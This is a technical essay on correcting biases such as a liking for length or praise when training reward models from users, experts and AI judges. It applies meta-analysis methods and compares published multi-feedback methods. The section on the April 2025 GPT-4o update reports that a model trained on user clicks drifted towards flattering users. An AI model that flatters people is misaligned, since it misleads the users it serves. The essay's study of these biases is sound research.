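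A second test used 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. Kallus and colleagues kept a random sample of pupils from rural and inner-city schools as the trusted source. They deleted small-class pupils with above-median scores from the rest of the data, which made small classes look less effective than they were. The two-step estimates were consistently more accurate than those from either source alone. This bias was also artificial, although they hadn't designed it to be linear.

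### Correcting a liking for length

To adapt the method to pairwise feedback, the company can fit a reward model to its users' rankings, freeze it, and then fit only a correction to the experts' choices:

log-odds that an expert picks A over B = users' gap + k × (difference in features)

Suppose the users' model rewards length by 0.8 per 100 words, with a negligible standard error. On a random sample of the same pairs, trusted raters reward length by 0.3 per 100 words, with a standard error of 0.1. The estimated bias is then 0.5 per 100 words, also with a standard error of 0.1, and the company subtracts it.

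The users contribute nothing to the corrected value for length, because 0.8 − 0.5 is just the trusted raters' 0.3. The correction is still worthwhile because it lets the company keep everything else in the users' model. Suppose users judge reply A's content to be better than reply B's by 1.0, but B is longer.

| B is longer by | Users' gap in favour of A | Corrected gap | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
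| 0 words | 1.0 | 1.0 | near 0 |
| 50 words | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 200 words | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 400 words | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

At 200 words, the correction reverses the verdict, with a 95% interval from just above 0 to 0.8. At 400 words, the company can't tell which reply is better. More rankings wouldn't help, since all the uncertainty in the last column comes from the trusted raters. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many of their judgements.

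The column also leaves out several kinds of uncertainty. The standard error for replies of equal length is near zero only because the calculation treats length as the users' only bias. The company can ask assessors, as before, how far other biases could shift a typical gap. If the answer is 0.3 in either direction, the standard error at 200 words rises from 0.2 to 0.36 and the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.1.

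The bias may also not follow a straight line. Suppose users' liking for length levels off after 300 extra words, and the bias never exceeds 1.5. Suppose also that the trusted raters saw only pairs that differed by up to 200 words. For a reply that is 1,000 words longer, the company would subtract 5.0, which is 3.5 too much. Training could then push the assistant towards replies that are far too short. The company can guard against this by having the trusted raters also judge replies from the newly trained assistant.

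A difference in reliability can also look like a bias. Suppose the raters penalize a factual error by 1.0 and users by 0.5. If users care about errors as much as the raters do but choose more erratically, the raters' β is twice as high, so their 0.3 for length is only 0.15 in the users' units and the bias is 0.65. But if users miss some errors, the two scales may be the same, in which case the bias is still 0.5. To tell these cases apart, the company would need a feature that it believes both groups judge without bias.

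### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Developers can also ask another AI model to compare replies, which is much cheaper than asking people. A few human judgements can correct its labels if the company chooses the pairs for human review at random. The corrected share is

AI judge's share on all pairs + average of (expert − AI judge) on the reviewed pairs

where each vote counts as 1 for the frank reply and 0 for the agreeable one. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and a general version for machine learning is known as prediction-powered inference.

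Suppose the AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and favours the frank reply in 61% of them. Experts review 400 random pairs. In 12% of these pairs the experts favour the frank reply and the judge doesn't, and in 3% the reverse is true. Adding the difference of 9 points to the judge's 61% gives a corrected share of 70%. Its standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for an estimate from the experts' labels alone.

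The gain disappears if the judge is less accurate. If the two kinds of disagreement were 20% and 5%, the standard error would be 2.4 points, slightly worse than without the AI. Multiplying the judge's votes by a factor below 1 in both parts of the formula fixes this. The best factor depends on how strongly the judge's votes correlate with the experts', and it reduces the standard error to 1.7 points with the more accurate judge and 2.0 with the less accurate one.

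With the best factor and unlimited AI labels, the value of each human judgement rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between expert and AI votes. In the first case ρ is 0.68, so the 400 expert judgements count as about 750. Even a correlation of 0.9 would make them count as only about 2,100. Cheap labels can stretch a trusted source, but by an amount that depends on their quality rather than their number.

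This correction makes no assumption about the form of the bias, because the reviewed pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. However, it corrects only the average, and a reward model has to score individual replies. To train a reward model, the company can correct the loss instead. It takes the average loss on all the AI labels, subtracts the average loss on the AI labels of the reviewed pairs, and adds the average loss on the experts' labels of those pairs. With few reviewed pairs, the corrected loss can be very noisy, and a simple correction with a few features may work better.

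### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company adds a large biased source without correcting for the bias. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, and says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal was useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

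OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. The user trials that persuaded it to release the update were A/B tests, which give users different versions, normally assigned at random. Random assignment prevents confounding, but these tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users like flattery, they will favor it in the tests as well as in the training data, so the tests had the same bias as the signal they were meant to check.

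The expert testers were the closest thing to a trusted source. Their warning was hard to use because they hadn't explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation for flattery. A few hundred blind expert judgements on pairs of responses that differed in flattery would have provided an estimate of the experts' view, with a standard error.

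OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and block releases based on expert judgement even when A/B tests look good. In its first account of the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On the bias checklist, this is an external bias in the outcome, because the clicks recorded how users felt at the time, not how well the assistant served them later.

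### When no source is a gold standard

All these methods depend on a trusted source, which human feedback may lack. Experts have biases too, and nobody can check their judgments against the true reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing more behaviour can't solve this problem.

One model describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The proof of this assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data or experiments would not help identify the correct reward function.

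In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confident play that he will. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward function and planner. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way, and another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. They argue that a sensible explanation will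 be more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is, but they don't prove this part. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

Their conclusion is that an analyst needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that don't come from the behaviour itself. Trusting a source is one such assumption, and it can be enough for the company's purposes. If θ is the true gap, then apart from noise

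users' gap = θ + users' bias

experts' gap = θ + experts' bias

These two equations have three unknowns, so the data determine only the difference between the biases. If the company assumes the experts' bias is zero, it can solve for both θ and the users' bias without explaining how users think or listing everything that influences them.

Medical trials also rely on normative assumptions, such as that fewer heart attacks are better, which hardly anyone disputes. The assumption that a person's judgement after an hour's thought is the right standard for an assistant is more controversial. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Two panels of experts might therefore produce different corrections, so the company should try more than one panel.

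The company also doesn't have to assume that the experts' bias is exactly zero. If it estimates their bias towards length at 0 ± 0.1 per 100 words, the standard error of the corrected reward for length rises from 0.10 to 0.14. How much uncertainty to allow for depends on the type of bias. Experts who read praise for somebody else's plan have no obvious reason to be swayed by it, so the company can reasonably trust them on flattery. It has less reason to trust them on length, since the lawyers who compared legal documents seemed to be swayed by length despite their expertise.

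## How existing methods weight their sources

Reward-learning researchers have designed methods for combining several types of feedback, and the company could adopt one instead of building its own corrections. To judge such a method by the standards of evidence synthesis, the company needs to know what sets each source's influence, what happens when only one source grows, and whether the model includes a term for bias and allows for different noise levels and shared errors between sources. The papers rarely discuss all of this, but most of the answers can be worked out from the loss function.

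### Demonstrations first, preferences after

For several years, researchers mostly trained on demonstrations first and then on preferences, which in this literature are usually pairwise comparisons. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) had an agent copy expert demonstrations and then refined its behaviour with preferences. Bıyık and colleagues (2022) used demonstrations to form a prior over reward functions, then updated it with people's answers to comparison questions. Developers still often train language models in this order, as Brown, Ek and Mullins note in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025).

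Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whichever source comes first, because it multiplies the prior by both likelihoods. With a neural network, however, later training can overwrite earlier training. Suppose each step of fine-tuning moves a fitted reward 1% of the way towards the value that the comparisons favour. After 100 steps, the demonstrations still have 37% of the influence on that reward, and after 500 steps they have 0.7%. The length of the second stage therefore determines the weights, and it need not reflect how noisy or biased either source is. Brown and colleagues warn that information found only in the demonstrations may be forgotten or never used.

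Gao and colleagues adapted both approaches to eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 100 comparisons for each task. A learner that used only the comparisons succeeded in 45% of attempts, averaged over the tasks. The success rate was 42% when the learner first copied the demonstration, and 22% when its reward model was first trained on the demonstration. One demonstration is very little, so the original methods might do better with more. But the learner with the pretrained reward model did about half as well as the one that used only comparisons, even though it had strictly more information.

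Mehta and Losey (2024) trained on demonstrations, corrections and preferences together by adding up a loss for each. Baur and colleagues point out that design choices, such as how often each type of feedback is sampled during training, determine the relative influence of those losses. A sampling rate works like the loss weights described earlier. If half the items in every training step come from users, users have half the influence whether they supplied 100 rankings or 10,000.

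### Preferences and demonstrations in one loss

Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, turns every piece of feedback into an ordering of behaviours. A comparison orders two behaviours. A set of good demonstrations ranks above everything the agent has done, and a set of bad ones ranks below it. For each behaviour i in an ordering, the likelihood is

P(i ranks first) = exp(β r(i)) / [exp(β r(i)) + Σ exp(β r(k))]

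where the sum runs over every behaviour k that the ordering places below i. Feedback of the same type from the same source shares one β, so the noise can differ between sources, although someone has to supply the values. The formula has no term for bias, and the method multiplies the likelihoods of different orderings as if their errors were independent.

LEOPARD gives each source influence in proportion to its size. Brown and colleagues reason that with 1,000 preferences and one demonstration, fitting the preferences well probably matters more. This reasoning is correct if the sources differ only in noise. For the company's data, the method amounts to plain pooling, and the 10,000 user rankings would far outweigh the 25 expert judgements.

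LEOPARD's treatment of demonstrations also introduces a bias. It assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the agent does now or later, which becomes false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. If the company's expert writes stiffly, LEOPARD will still rank the expert's reply above every reply the assistant writes, including better ones. This error always favours the demonstrator, so more training rounds won't average it out.

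Brown and colleagues' tests were unlikely to reveal this, because their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. But in one environment they had to relax the corresponding assumption about bad demonstrations, because an untrained agent could easily behave as badly as those demonstrations. Gao and colleagues tested a related method that generates artificial comparisons in which the demonstration beats ordinary behaviour. On one task, the method's success rate fell from 68% to 39% when the number of real comparisons rose from 100 to 200. They think the artificial comparisons probably contradicted the real ones.

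With small amounts of simulated feedback, LEOPARD outperformed two earlier methods in all four environments that Brown and colleagues tried. When they varied the mix of feedback but kept the total amount roughly comparable, good demonstrations alone did best in two environments, preferences with good demonstrations did best in a third, and preferences with both good and bad demonstrations did best in the fourth.

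LEOPARD also offers a way to combine edits and critiques with preferences. Brown and colleagues say that language-model training makes little principled use of feedback types other than preferences. They list orderings for several of these types but have not tested them. In these orderings, an edited reply ranks above the original, and every approved reply ranks above every disapproved one.

The ordering for edits suits the company fairly well. If a user corrects a date and leaves bad advice alone, both versions contain the advice, so the comparison provides no evidence about it. The broad interpretation of corrections would instead count the unchanged advice as good. The ordering for critiques is riskier. A pleasant reply about holidays that got a thumbs-up would rank above a careful reply about debt that got a thumbs-down, and the reward model could learn to score difficult subjects low.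 The company could avoid this by ordering only replies to the same message, but users' liking for praise would still affect the ratings.

Gao and colleagues' own method, Search-Based Preference Weighting, gives demonstrations a different job. A comparison of two long behaviours doesn't show which steps people liked, so the method uses demonstrations to guess. For each step t, it finds the most similar step in any demonstration and measures the distance dₜ between them. The step's weight is

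wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₛ/τ), summing over all steps s of the behaviour

and the comparison model uses the weighted sum of the steps' rewards. Here τ is a setting that controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 0.7, which worked best in their tests, a step at distance 0.2 gets 88% of the weight in a two-step behaviour whose other step is at distance 1.6.

Across the eight tasks, the method succeeded in 62% of attempts with 100 comparisons and 69% with 200. In one of the few tests of a combined method with real people, Gao and colleagues also collected 200 comparisons from experienced annotators on each of two tasks. Their method's success rates were 56% and 70%, compared with 19% and 39% for a method that used only preferences.

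These weights apply to steps within a comparison, so they can't make one source count less than another. They can even amplify a bias. Suppose users choose a reply because of one sentence of praise, and the expert's demonstrations contain nothing like it. The sentence gets a low weight, so the model must assign a larger reward to praise to fit the same choices. Lowering β for a biased source has the same effect.

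### Averaging separate reward models

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six types of simulated feedback and then averaged the models' scores. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They used ten environments, of which six involved a simulated body learning to move, three were driving tasks and one was a robot-arm task.

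They combined the rewards predicted from each feedback type using a plain average and an average weighted by uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the spread of predictions within a small ensemble of models for each type, and gave types with less spread more weight. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, the combined reward did as well as the best single type. In Walker2d, where a body learns to walk, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. Their preliminary experiments suggested that a selected subset of types works better than all six.

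Weighting by uncertainty does not protect against a source whose estimates are biased but have low uncertainty. The models in an ensemble learn from the same data, so their predictions will agree when the data are plentiful, even if every model has learned the same bias. The company's two sources show this effect if the spread of each ensemble matches the standard error calculated earlier.

| | Users | Experts | Combined gap |
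| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated gap | −0.20 | 0.94 | |
| Spread | 0.02 | 0.45 | |
| Share under a plain average | 50% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Share under weights of 1/spread | 96% | 4% | −0.15 |

The plain average favours the frank reply, while the uncertainty-weighted average favours the agreeable one. If the company collected 100 times as many rankings, the users' spread would fall to 0.002 and the weighted gap would move to about −0.20, the users' own estimate. A plain average isn't safe either, since it got the right answer here only because half the weight happened to go to the better source.

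Uncertainty weights help with the problem Metz and colleagues had in mind, a model that has seen too little relevant data. A large spread would show that the experts' model has little basis for its scores on a topic the experts never judged, but the users' model would then determine the scores for that topic almost entirely.

### One reward function with a likelihood for each type

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, learns one reward function from all feedback types instead of a separate reward model for each. Each feedback type has its own likelihood, which gives the probability of people's feedback under a given reward function. A neural network outputs the mean and variance of a reward distribution for each situation and action. Training adjusts the network so that rewards drawn from these distributions make the comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops probable, while a penalty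 keeps the distributions close to a prior.

The likelihoods for comparisons, demonstrations and ratings are the ones described earlier. For stops, the chance that a supervisor who hasn't yet intervened does so at a given step is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

where the shortfall measures how much worse the agent's actions have been than the best ones available, with recent actions counting most, and λ is the supervisor's strictness.

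As noted earlier, fitting one reward to all the feedback did better than averaging separate models in each of four environments, but this doesn't mean that adding another type of feedback always helps. Baur and colleagues also compared different mixtures of feedback on three grids, keeping the total at 64 items on each grid. The table gives the return on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best achievable.

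| Feedback | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards | Grid with a trap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 59 | 70 | 75 |
| Comparisons and ratings | 65 | 59 | 76 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 99 | 88 | 56 |
| All four types | 62 | 53 | 46 |

On every grid, all four types together did much worse than the best pair, so some of the benefit of using more types in other tests may come from having more data. The best pair also varied, and the search that divided the 64 items among the types scored each attempt by its return under the true reward. A company can't observe the true reward, so it would need a trusted source to make the same choice.

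High returns are also weak evidence that the learned reward is correct. Metz and colleagues found little relationship between a reward model's correlation with the true reward and the performance of the agent trained on it. In one environment with a simulated human body, agents performed nearly as well as an expert despite a low correlation. Baur and colleagues found that the most accurate reward function didn't always produce the best behaviour. Gao and colleagues avoided one popular benchmark because earlier work had achieved high returns on it with incorrect rewards. A method could therefore learn a bias from one source and still do well on these tests.

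### A hidden exponent

Baur and colleagues say that MAVRL needs no hand-set loss weights, because the assumed noise in each type determines its influence. In a summary for general readers, Baur and colleagues go further and say that the model works out for itself how much each type should count. The objective as they write it doesn't quite support either claim. A full Bayesian analysis would add up the log-likelihoods of all the items:

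Σ log p(item), summing over every item of every type

MAVRL instead takes the average within each type before adding the types together:

Σ (1/nₘ) × [sum of log p(item) over the items of type m]

where nₘ is the number of items of type m. As with the averaged losses discussed earlier, dividing by nₘ gives each item a discount exponent proportional to 1/nₘ. In one set of grid experiments, Baur and colleagues used 64 comparisons, one demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The single demonstration then counts 64 times as much as one comparison, relative to a full Bayesian analysis, and each stop counts a quarter as much. The noise model still matters, since a type with a higher assumed β has more influence per item, but the number of items does not.

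The penalty that keeps the rewards close to the prior also has a weight, λ_KL. Dividing the whole objective by λ_KL shows that each type of feedback enters the posterior as if it had 1/λ_KL items, whatever its real size. Baur and colleagues searched for good values of λ_KL between 0.001 and 2, so a type could count as anything from 1,000 items to half an item. MAVRL's variances therefore depend partly on a training setting, and a meta-analyst would need to check them against known answers before using them as standard errors.

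If the sources are unbiased, averaging within types wastes information. When one source has 64 comparisons and another has 256 equally noisy ones, inverse-variance weighting gives them 20% and 80% of the weight. Averaging within types gives them half each, which makes the variance of the result 56% higher.

Averaging limits the error when the large source is biased. The company's pooled share for the frank reply stays at the 58.5% calculated earlier, however many rankings the users supply. A bias variance similarly caps a source's weight, but the cap from averaging is the same for every type of feedback and was not chosen by considering how biased each type might be.

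The verdict also depends on how the company sorts its data. If the company divides the users' feedback into five types, each favouring the frank reply 45% of the time, the experts' influence falls from a half to a sixth. The pooled figure becomes (0.72 + 5 × 0.45)/6, or 49.5%, and the verdict switches to the agreeable reply, even though the users' judgements and bias haven't changed. MAVRL treats feedback items as independent given the reward, so it cannot represent a single liking for praise that affects all five types.

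Baur and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of feedback give limited evidence about the effect of adding more feedback from one source. On the grid with a trap, doubling the comparisons from 64 to 128 raised the return of the four-type version from 83 to 87, and doubling the ratings instead raised it to 89. Adding a second demonstration lowered it to 78. These differences are small and could be noise, but they don't show the steady benefit that an unbiased source should provide.

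### What the robustness tests measure

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with wrong assumptions about each type of feedback. They simulated comparisons with β = 0.01 while the model assumed 5, and demonstrations with β = 0.1 while it assumed 10. They also added unmodeled noise to the ratings and made supervisors far less strict than the model assumed.

On two grids, the version with all four types handled noisier comparisons but not noisier demonstrations. It also kept at least 90% of its return when the ratings or the stops were wrong, while learners that relied on a single corrupted type kept as little as 10%. On a third grid, the four-type version kept 77% with corrupted demonstrations. Corrupting all four types at once was no worse than corrupting the demonstrations alone.

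Comparisons and demonstrations probably differ because errors average out across many comparisons but not across a handful of demonstrations. At β = 0.01, people's comparisons are almost coin flips. About half push the fitted gap in each direction, so the gap ends up near zero and the other feedback types determine the result. For demonstrations, an assumed β of 10 makes a nearly random path look like a deliberate route, so each wrong step counts as strong evidence for the wrong reward.

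Most of these tests misstate the amount of noise. The test with stops instead misstates strictness, which multiplies the shortfall. A model that assumes supervisors are 20 times stricter than they are will infer shortfalls 20 times too small. This proportional bias makes the stops less informative but doesn't reverse which behaviour looks better.

None of the tests includes people who consistently prefer something that the true reward doesn't value. When votes are nearly random, the other sources determine the result, but votes that lean the wrong way, like the users' 45% for the frank reply, count as evidence for the wrong answer, and the other sources have to outweigh it. The company therefore can't infer from the 90% figure that MAVRL would overcome the users' preference for praise.

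The missing experiment would be easy to run in simulation. For example, researchers could make the simulated raters add a fixed amount to their score for any path through a blue square, then increase the number of ratings. With no bias term to absorb the extra amount, the learned reward would probably include at least part of it. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback was simulated and leave systematic biases in real human feedback to future work.

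### How far more sources can help

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest theoretical treatment of bias from several sources. It analyses a learner that improves over K rounds. In each round, the learner and a fixed reference policy each produce one behaviour, and each of M sources judges which is better. The sources could be experts, users or other AI models.

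An ideal judge, who follows the true reward, would prefer the learner's behaviour with some probability. A source may have a different probability, and ω is a limit on how far any one source can depart from the ideal judge in total:

Σ |source's probability − ideal probability| ≤ ω, summing over the K rounds

The learner's regret is also a sum over rounds. Each round adds the difference between the best policy's chance of beating the reference and that of the policy the learner used, both according to the ideal judge. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds means an average shortfall of one percentage point.

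When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of order

√(K/M) + ω

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. The sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, so the upper and lower bounds grow in the same way. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the full upper bound also grows with the number of features in the reward function.

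The first term comes from noise and shrinks as the company adds sources, while the second comes from bias and does not shrink. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a standard algorithm that pools all the labels as if they were unbiased has regret of at least order ω√K, up to a maximum of K. The table gives values for 10,000 rounds. These values leave out the constants, so only the pattern is meaningful.

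| Average deviation per round | ω | Regret with 4 sources | Regret with 100 sources | Pooling as if unbiased, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 10 | 60 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | 50 | 100 | 60 | 5,000 |
| 25 points | 2,500 | 2,550 | 2,510 | 10,000 |

The last row uses the company's assumption that its users are 25 percentage points away from the truth. In that case, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 hardly changes the bound. Running more rounds doesn't reduce the average shortfall either, because a constant deviation makes ω grow in proportion to K.

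An example from the proof shows why nothing can remove the ω term. The learner has two options. The ideal judge prefers one to the reference 55% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source answers by flipping a coin. Over 10,000 rounds, each source departs from the ideal by at most 500 in total. The learner can't find out which option is better however many sources it consults, so its regret averages at least 250 across the two possible cases.

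This result resembles the limit in Welton and colleagues' model of flawed trials, where adding trials does not reduce the shared part of the bias. Shi and colleagues assume that the noise in different sources' labels is independent, but allow every source to be biased in the same direction. If the sources' biases were independent and centred on zero, adding sources would reduce the average bias as well as the noise, and the worst-case bound would be too pessimistic.

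The algorithm gives each past round a weight, which applies equally to all M labels from that round. The weight is low when the reward functions that are still plausible disagree strongly about the round's comparison, compared with how well earlier data had settled the matter. A biased label in such a round could move the estimate a long way, so lowering the round's weight limits the damage. The algorithm doesn't work out which source is biased, so if one expert and 99 users judge the same pair, each person's label makes up 1% of the round's total weight.

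The company would also have to choose an upper limit for ω before starting, and the guarantee can fail if that limit is too low. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a practical default. For 10,000 rounds and four sources, this gives a limit of 50, which is an average deviation of half a percentage point, far below the 25 points assumed for the company's users. As in bias-adjusted meta-analysis, somebody has to judge how large the bias might be, but here they don't have to judge its direction.

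The theory covers only part of the problem of combining different types of feedback. All the sources give comparisons of the same pairs, so no source can be larger than another. The ideal judge also has one fixed level of noise. If a reward gap leads the ideal judge to pick the better behaviour 73% of the time, a person with half the β will pick it 62% of the time. That difference of 11 points counts towards ω, even though the person has no bias towards either behaviour.

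When the learner also has to discover how the environment responds to its actions, the regret has another term that grows with √K. This term doesn't shrink with M, because a hundred people judging one behaviour still provide only one observation of the environment.

### The answers side by side

The table compares the methods on the five questions, with bias-adjusted meta-analysis in the last row. MAVRL and LEOPARD come closest to it in how they treat noise, and only Shi and colleagues' algorithm explicitly allows for bias.

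| Method | What sets a source's influence | Can noise differ by source? | Is there a term for bias? | Can sources share a bias? | What happens as one source grows? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations, then preferences | With neural networks, the order and length of training | Not explicitly in fine-tuning | No | No | Longer training on the later source can overwrite the earlier one |
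| Summed losses (Mehta and Losey) | Design choices such as sampling rates | Yes, if each type has its own β | No | No | Nothing, if the sampling rate is fixed |
| LEOPARD (Brown and colleagues) | Its size and β | Yes | No | No | Its influence grows in proportion |
| Search-Based Preference Weighting (Gao and colleagues) | Preferences train the reward; demonstrations weight the steps | No | No | No | More preferences have more influence; more demonstrations only change the step weights |
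| Plain average (Metz and colleagues) | An equal share for each type | No | No | No | Its share stays the same |
| Uncertainty-weighted average (Metz and colleagues) | Agreement within its ensemble | Indirectly | No | No | Its share grows as its models agree more |
| MAVRL (Baur and colleagues) | The assumed noise, after averaging within each type | Yes | No | No | Its total weight stays the same |
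| Algorithm for imperfect preferences (Shi and colleagues) | Equal shares within a round; rounds differ in weight | No; differences count towards ω | A limit on its size, with no direction | Yes | Every source gives one label per round; adding sources reduces only noise |
| Bias-adjusted meta-analysis | Its noise and the uncertainty about its bias | Yes | Yes, with a direction and an uncertainty | Only in Welton and colleagues' version | Its weight rises to a ceiling |

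## Checking whether the sources can be pooled at all

All the methods compared so far return an answer no matter how badly the sources disagree. Medical reviewers measure the disagreement before they decide whether an average is worth reporting.

Suppose the company wants to know whether replies should open with a compliment. It has rankings from its users, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the same users, and comparisons by experts, with about 400 judgements from each source. On a common scale, the estimated preference for the compliment is 0.5 from the rankings, 0.4 from the clicks and −0.2 from the expert comparisons, each with a standard error of 0.1 (the numbers are invented).

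### Measuring disagreement

The standard measure is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances between the estimates and their pooled mean, each multiplied by the estimate's inverse-variance weight:

Q = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − pooled estimate)²

The pooled mean is 0.23, so Q is 100 × (0.27² + 0.17² + 0.43²), or about 28.7. If k sources differ only by noise, Q averages k − 1, which is 2 here, and a value of 28.7 or more would occur less than once in a million.

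A related index, I², gives the approximate percentage of the variation in the estimates that comes from heterogeneity instead of noise:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

This gives 26.7/28.7, or 93%. Analysts set negative values to zero.

The pooled mean of 0.23 has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.35, which contains none of the three estimates. The mean is about half of either user estimate and has the opposite sign to the experts' estimate. Deeks and colleagues warn that such an average may describe an effect that does not exist in any population and have an interval that is both meaningless and too narrow. A random-effects model, which adds τ² to every variance, would widen the interval but leave the mean at 0.23.

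I² is easy to misread because it measures heterogeneity relative to noise. It rises as each source gains data, even if the differences between sources stay the same. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) stresses this point and recommends reporting τ, the standard deviation of the true values, to describe the actual amount of heterogeneity.

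| Estimates | Judgements per source | Q | I² | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.4, −0.2 | 400 | 28.7 | 93% | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.4, −0.2 | 25 | 1.8 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.24, 0.18 | 10,000 | 18 | 89% | 0.06 |

With 25 judgements per source, the same conflict can't be distinguished from sampling noise. With 10,000, I² is nearly as high as in the first row, although all three sources favour the compliment by similar amounts. Large surveys often produce such values. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence studies in which the median I² was 96.9%. Cochrane's rough guide, in which anything above 75% counts as considerable heterogeneity, was meant for randomized trials, and the company shouldn't use it as a cut-off. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* adds that neither Q nor I² takes account of the threshold at which a decision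 would change.

To calculate Q for a reward model, the company can fit the model to each source separately and compare the predicted score gaps for the same pairs of replies. A neural network doesn't come with standard errors, but the company can estimate them by resampling the annotators, refitting each time and measuring how much the predicted gaps vary. It should resample annotators rather than single judgements, because judgements by the same person share that person's errors.

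Differences in β can also inflate Q, because they make the same true gap look larger or smaller. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether heterogeneity comes from the choice of scale.

### Sources that agree and are wrong

If we add 0.3 to all three estimates, they become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The pooled mean rises to 0.53, but each estimate is as far from the mean as before, so Q is still 28.7. A shared shift like this could happen if the replies with compliments were also longer and everyone favoured length. Q depends only on the differences between sources, so three identical estimates would give a Q of zero even if they were all wrong.

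Different types of feedback are likely to share biases when the same people supply them. Users who enjoy praise may rank the flattering reply first, give it a thumbs-up, and leave the praise in when they correct something else. If users don't know that a fund charges high fees, they won't penalize a reply for leaving the fees out, whether they are ranking, rating or editing. They may also omit the fees from demonstrations they write.

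Epidemiologists use the term triangulation for comparing results from methods with different flaws. Wolters (2025) notes in *Triangulation in biomedical research* that methods may agree only because they have similar biases, for example when they all use data in which the outcome is misclassified. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) write in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* that agreement is most convincing when the main biases would push the results in opposite directions. A fourth type of feedback from the same users would therefore be a weak check. But if users who like praise still preferred the reply without a compliment, their liking for praise could not explain the result.

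A negative control can reveal a shared bias directly. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, give the example of a mother's smoking during pregnancy and her child's later obesity. The father's smoking has similar social causes but should have little effect in the womb, so an association between his smoking and the child's obesity points to confounding. The company's earlier test, which adds praise to one of two equally good replies, is also a negative control. The company should run it separately for rankings, clicks, corrections and demonstrations. If several of them favor praise, they agree partly because they share a bias.

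### Leaving out one source at a time

The next check is to repeat the analysis without each source in turn.

| Source left out | Pooled gap | Q | I² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' rankings | 0.10 | 18.0 | 94% |
| Users' clicks | 0.15 | 24.5 | 96% |
| Experts' comparisons | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0% |

Without the experts, the sources no longer conflict. But the experts are the only source that doesn't come from people reading compliments addressed to them, and an analyst who always drops the outlier would discard it. Deeks and colleagues say that it is generally unwise to exclude studies because of their results. Nearly every study differs from the others in some way, so it is also easy to find a plausible excuse for excluding one. Deeks and colleagues recommend showing the results both with and without the outlier.

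The company should repeat the analysis leaving out each group of people in turn, not only each type of feedback. Without any feedback from users, the gap is −0.2 and the conclusion changes, which can't be seen in any of the three rows.

Leaving a source out of a reward model means retraining the model without it. Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ by chance, so the company also needs to train several models on all the sources. A source matters if removing it changes the model by more than these models differ from one another.

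### Conflict in an evidence network

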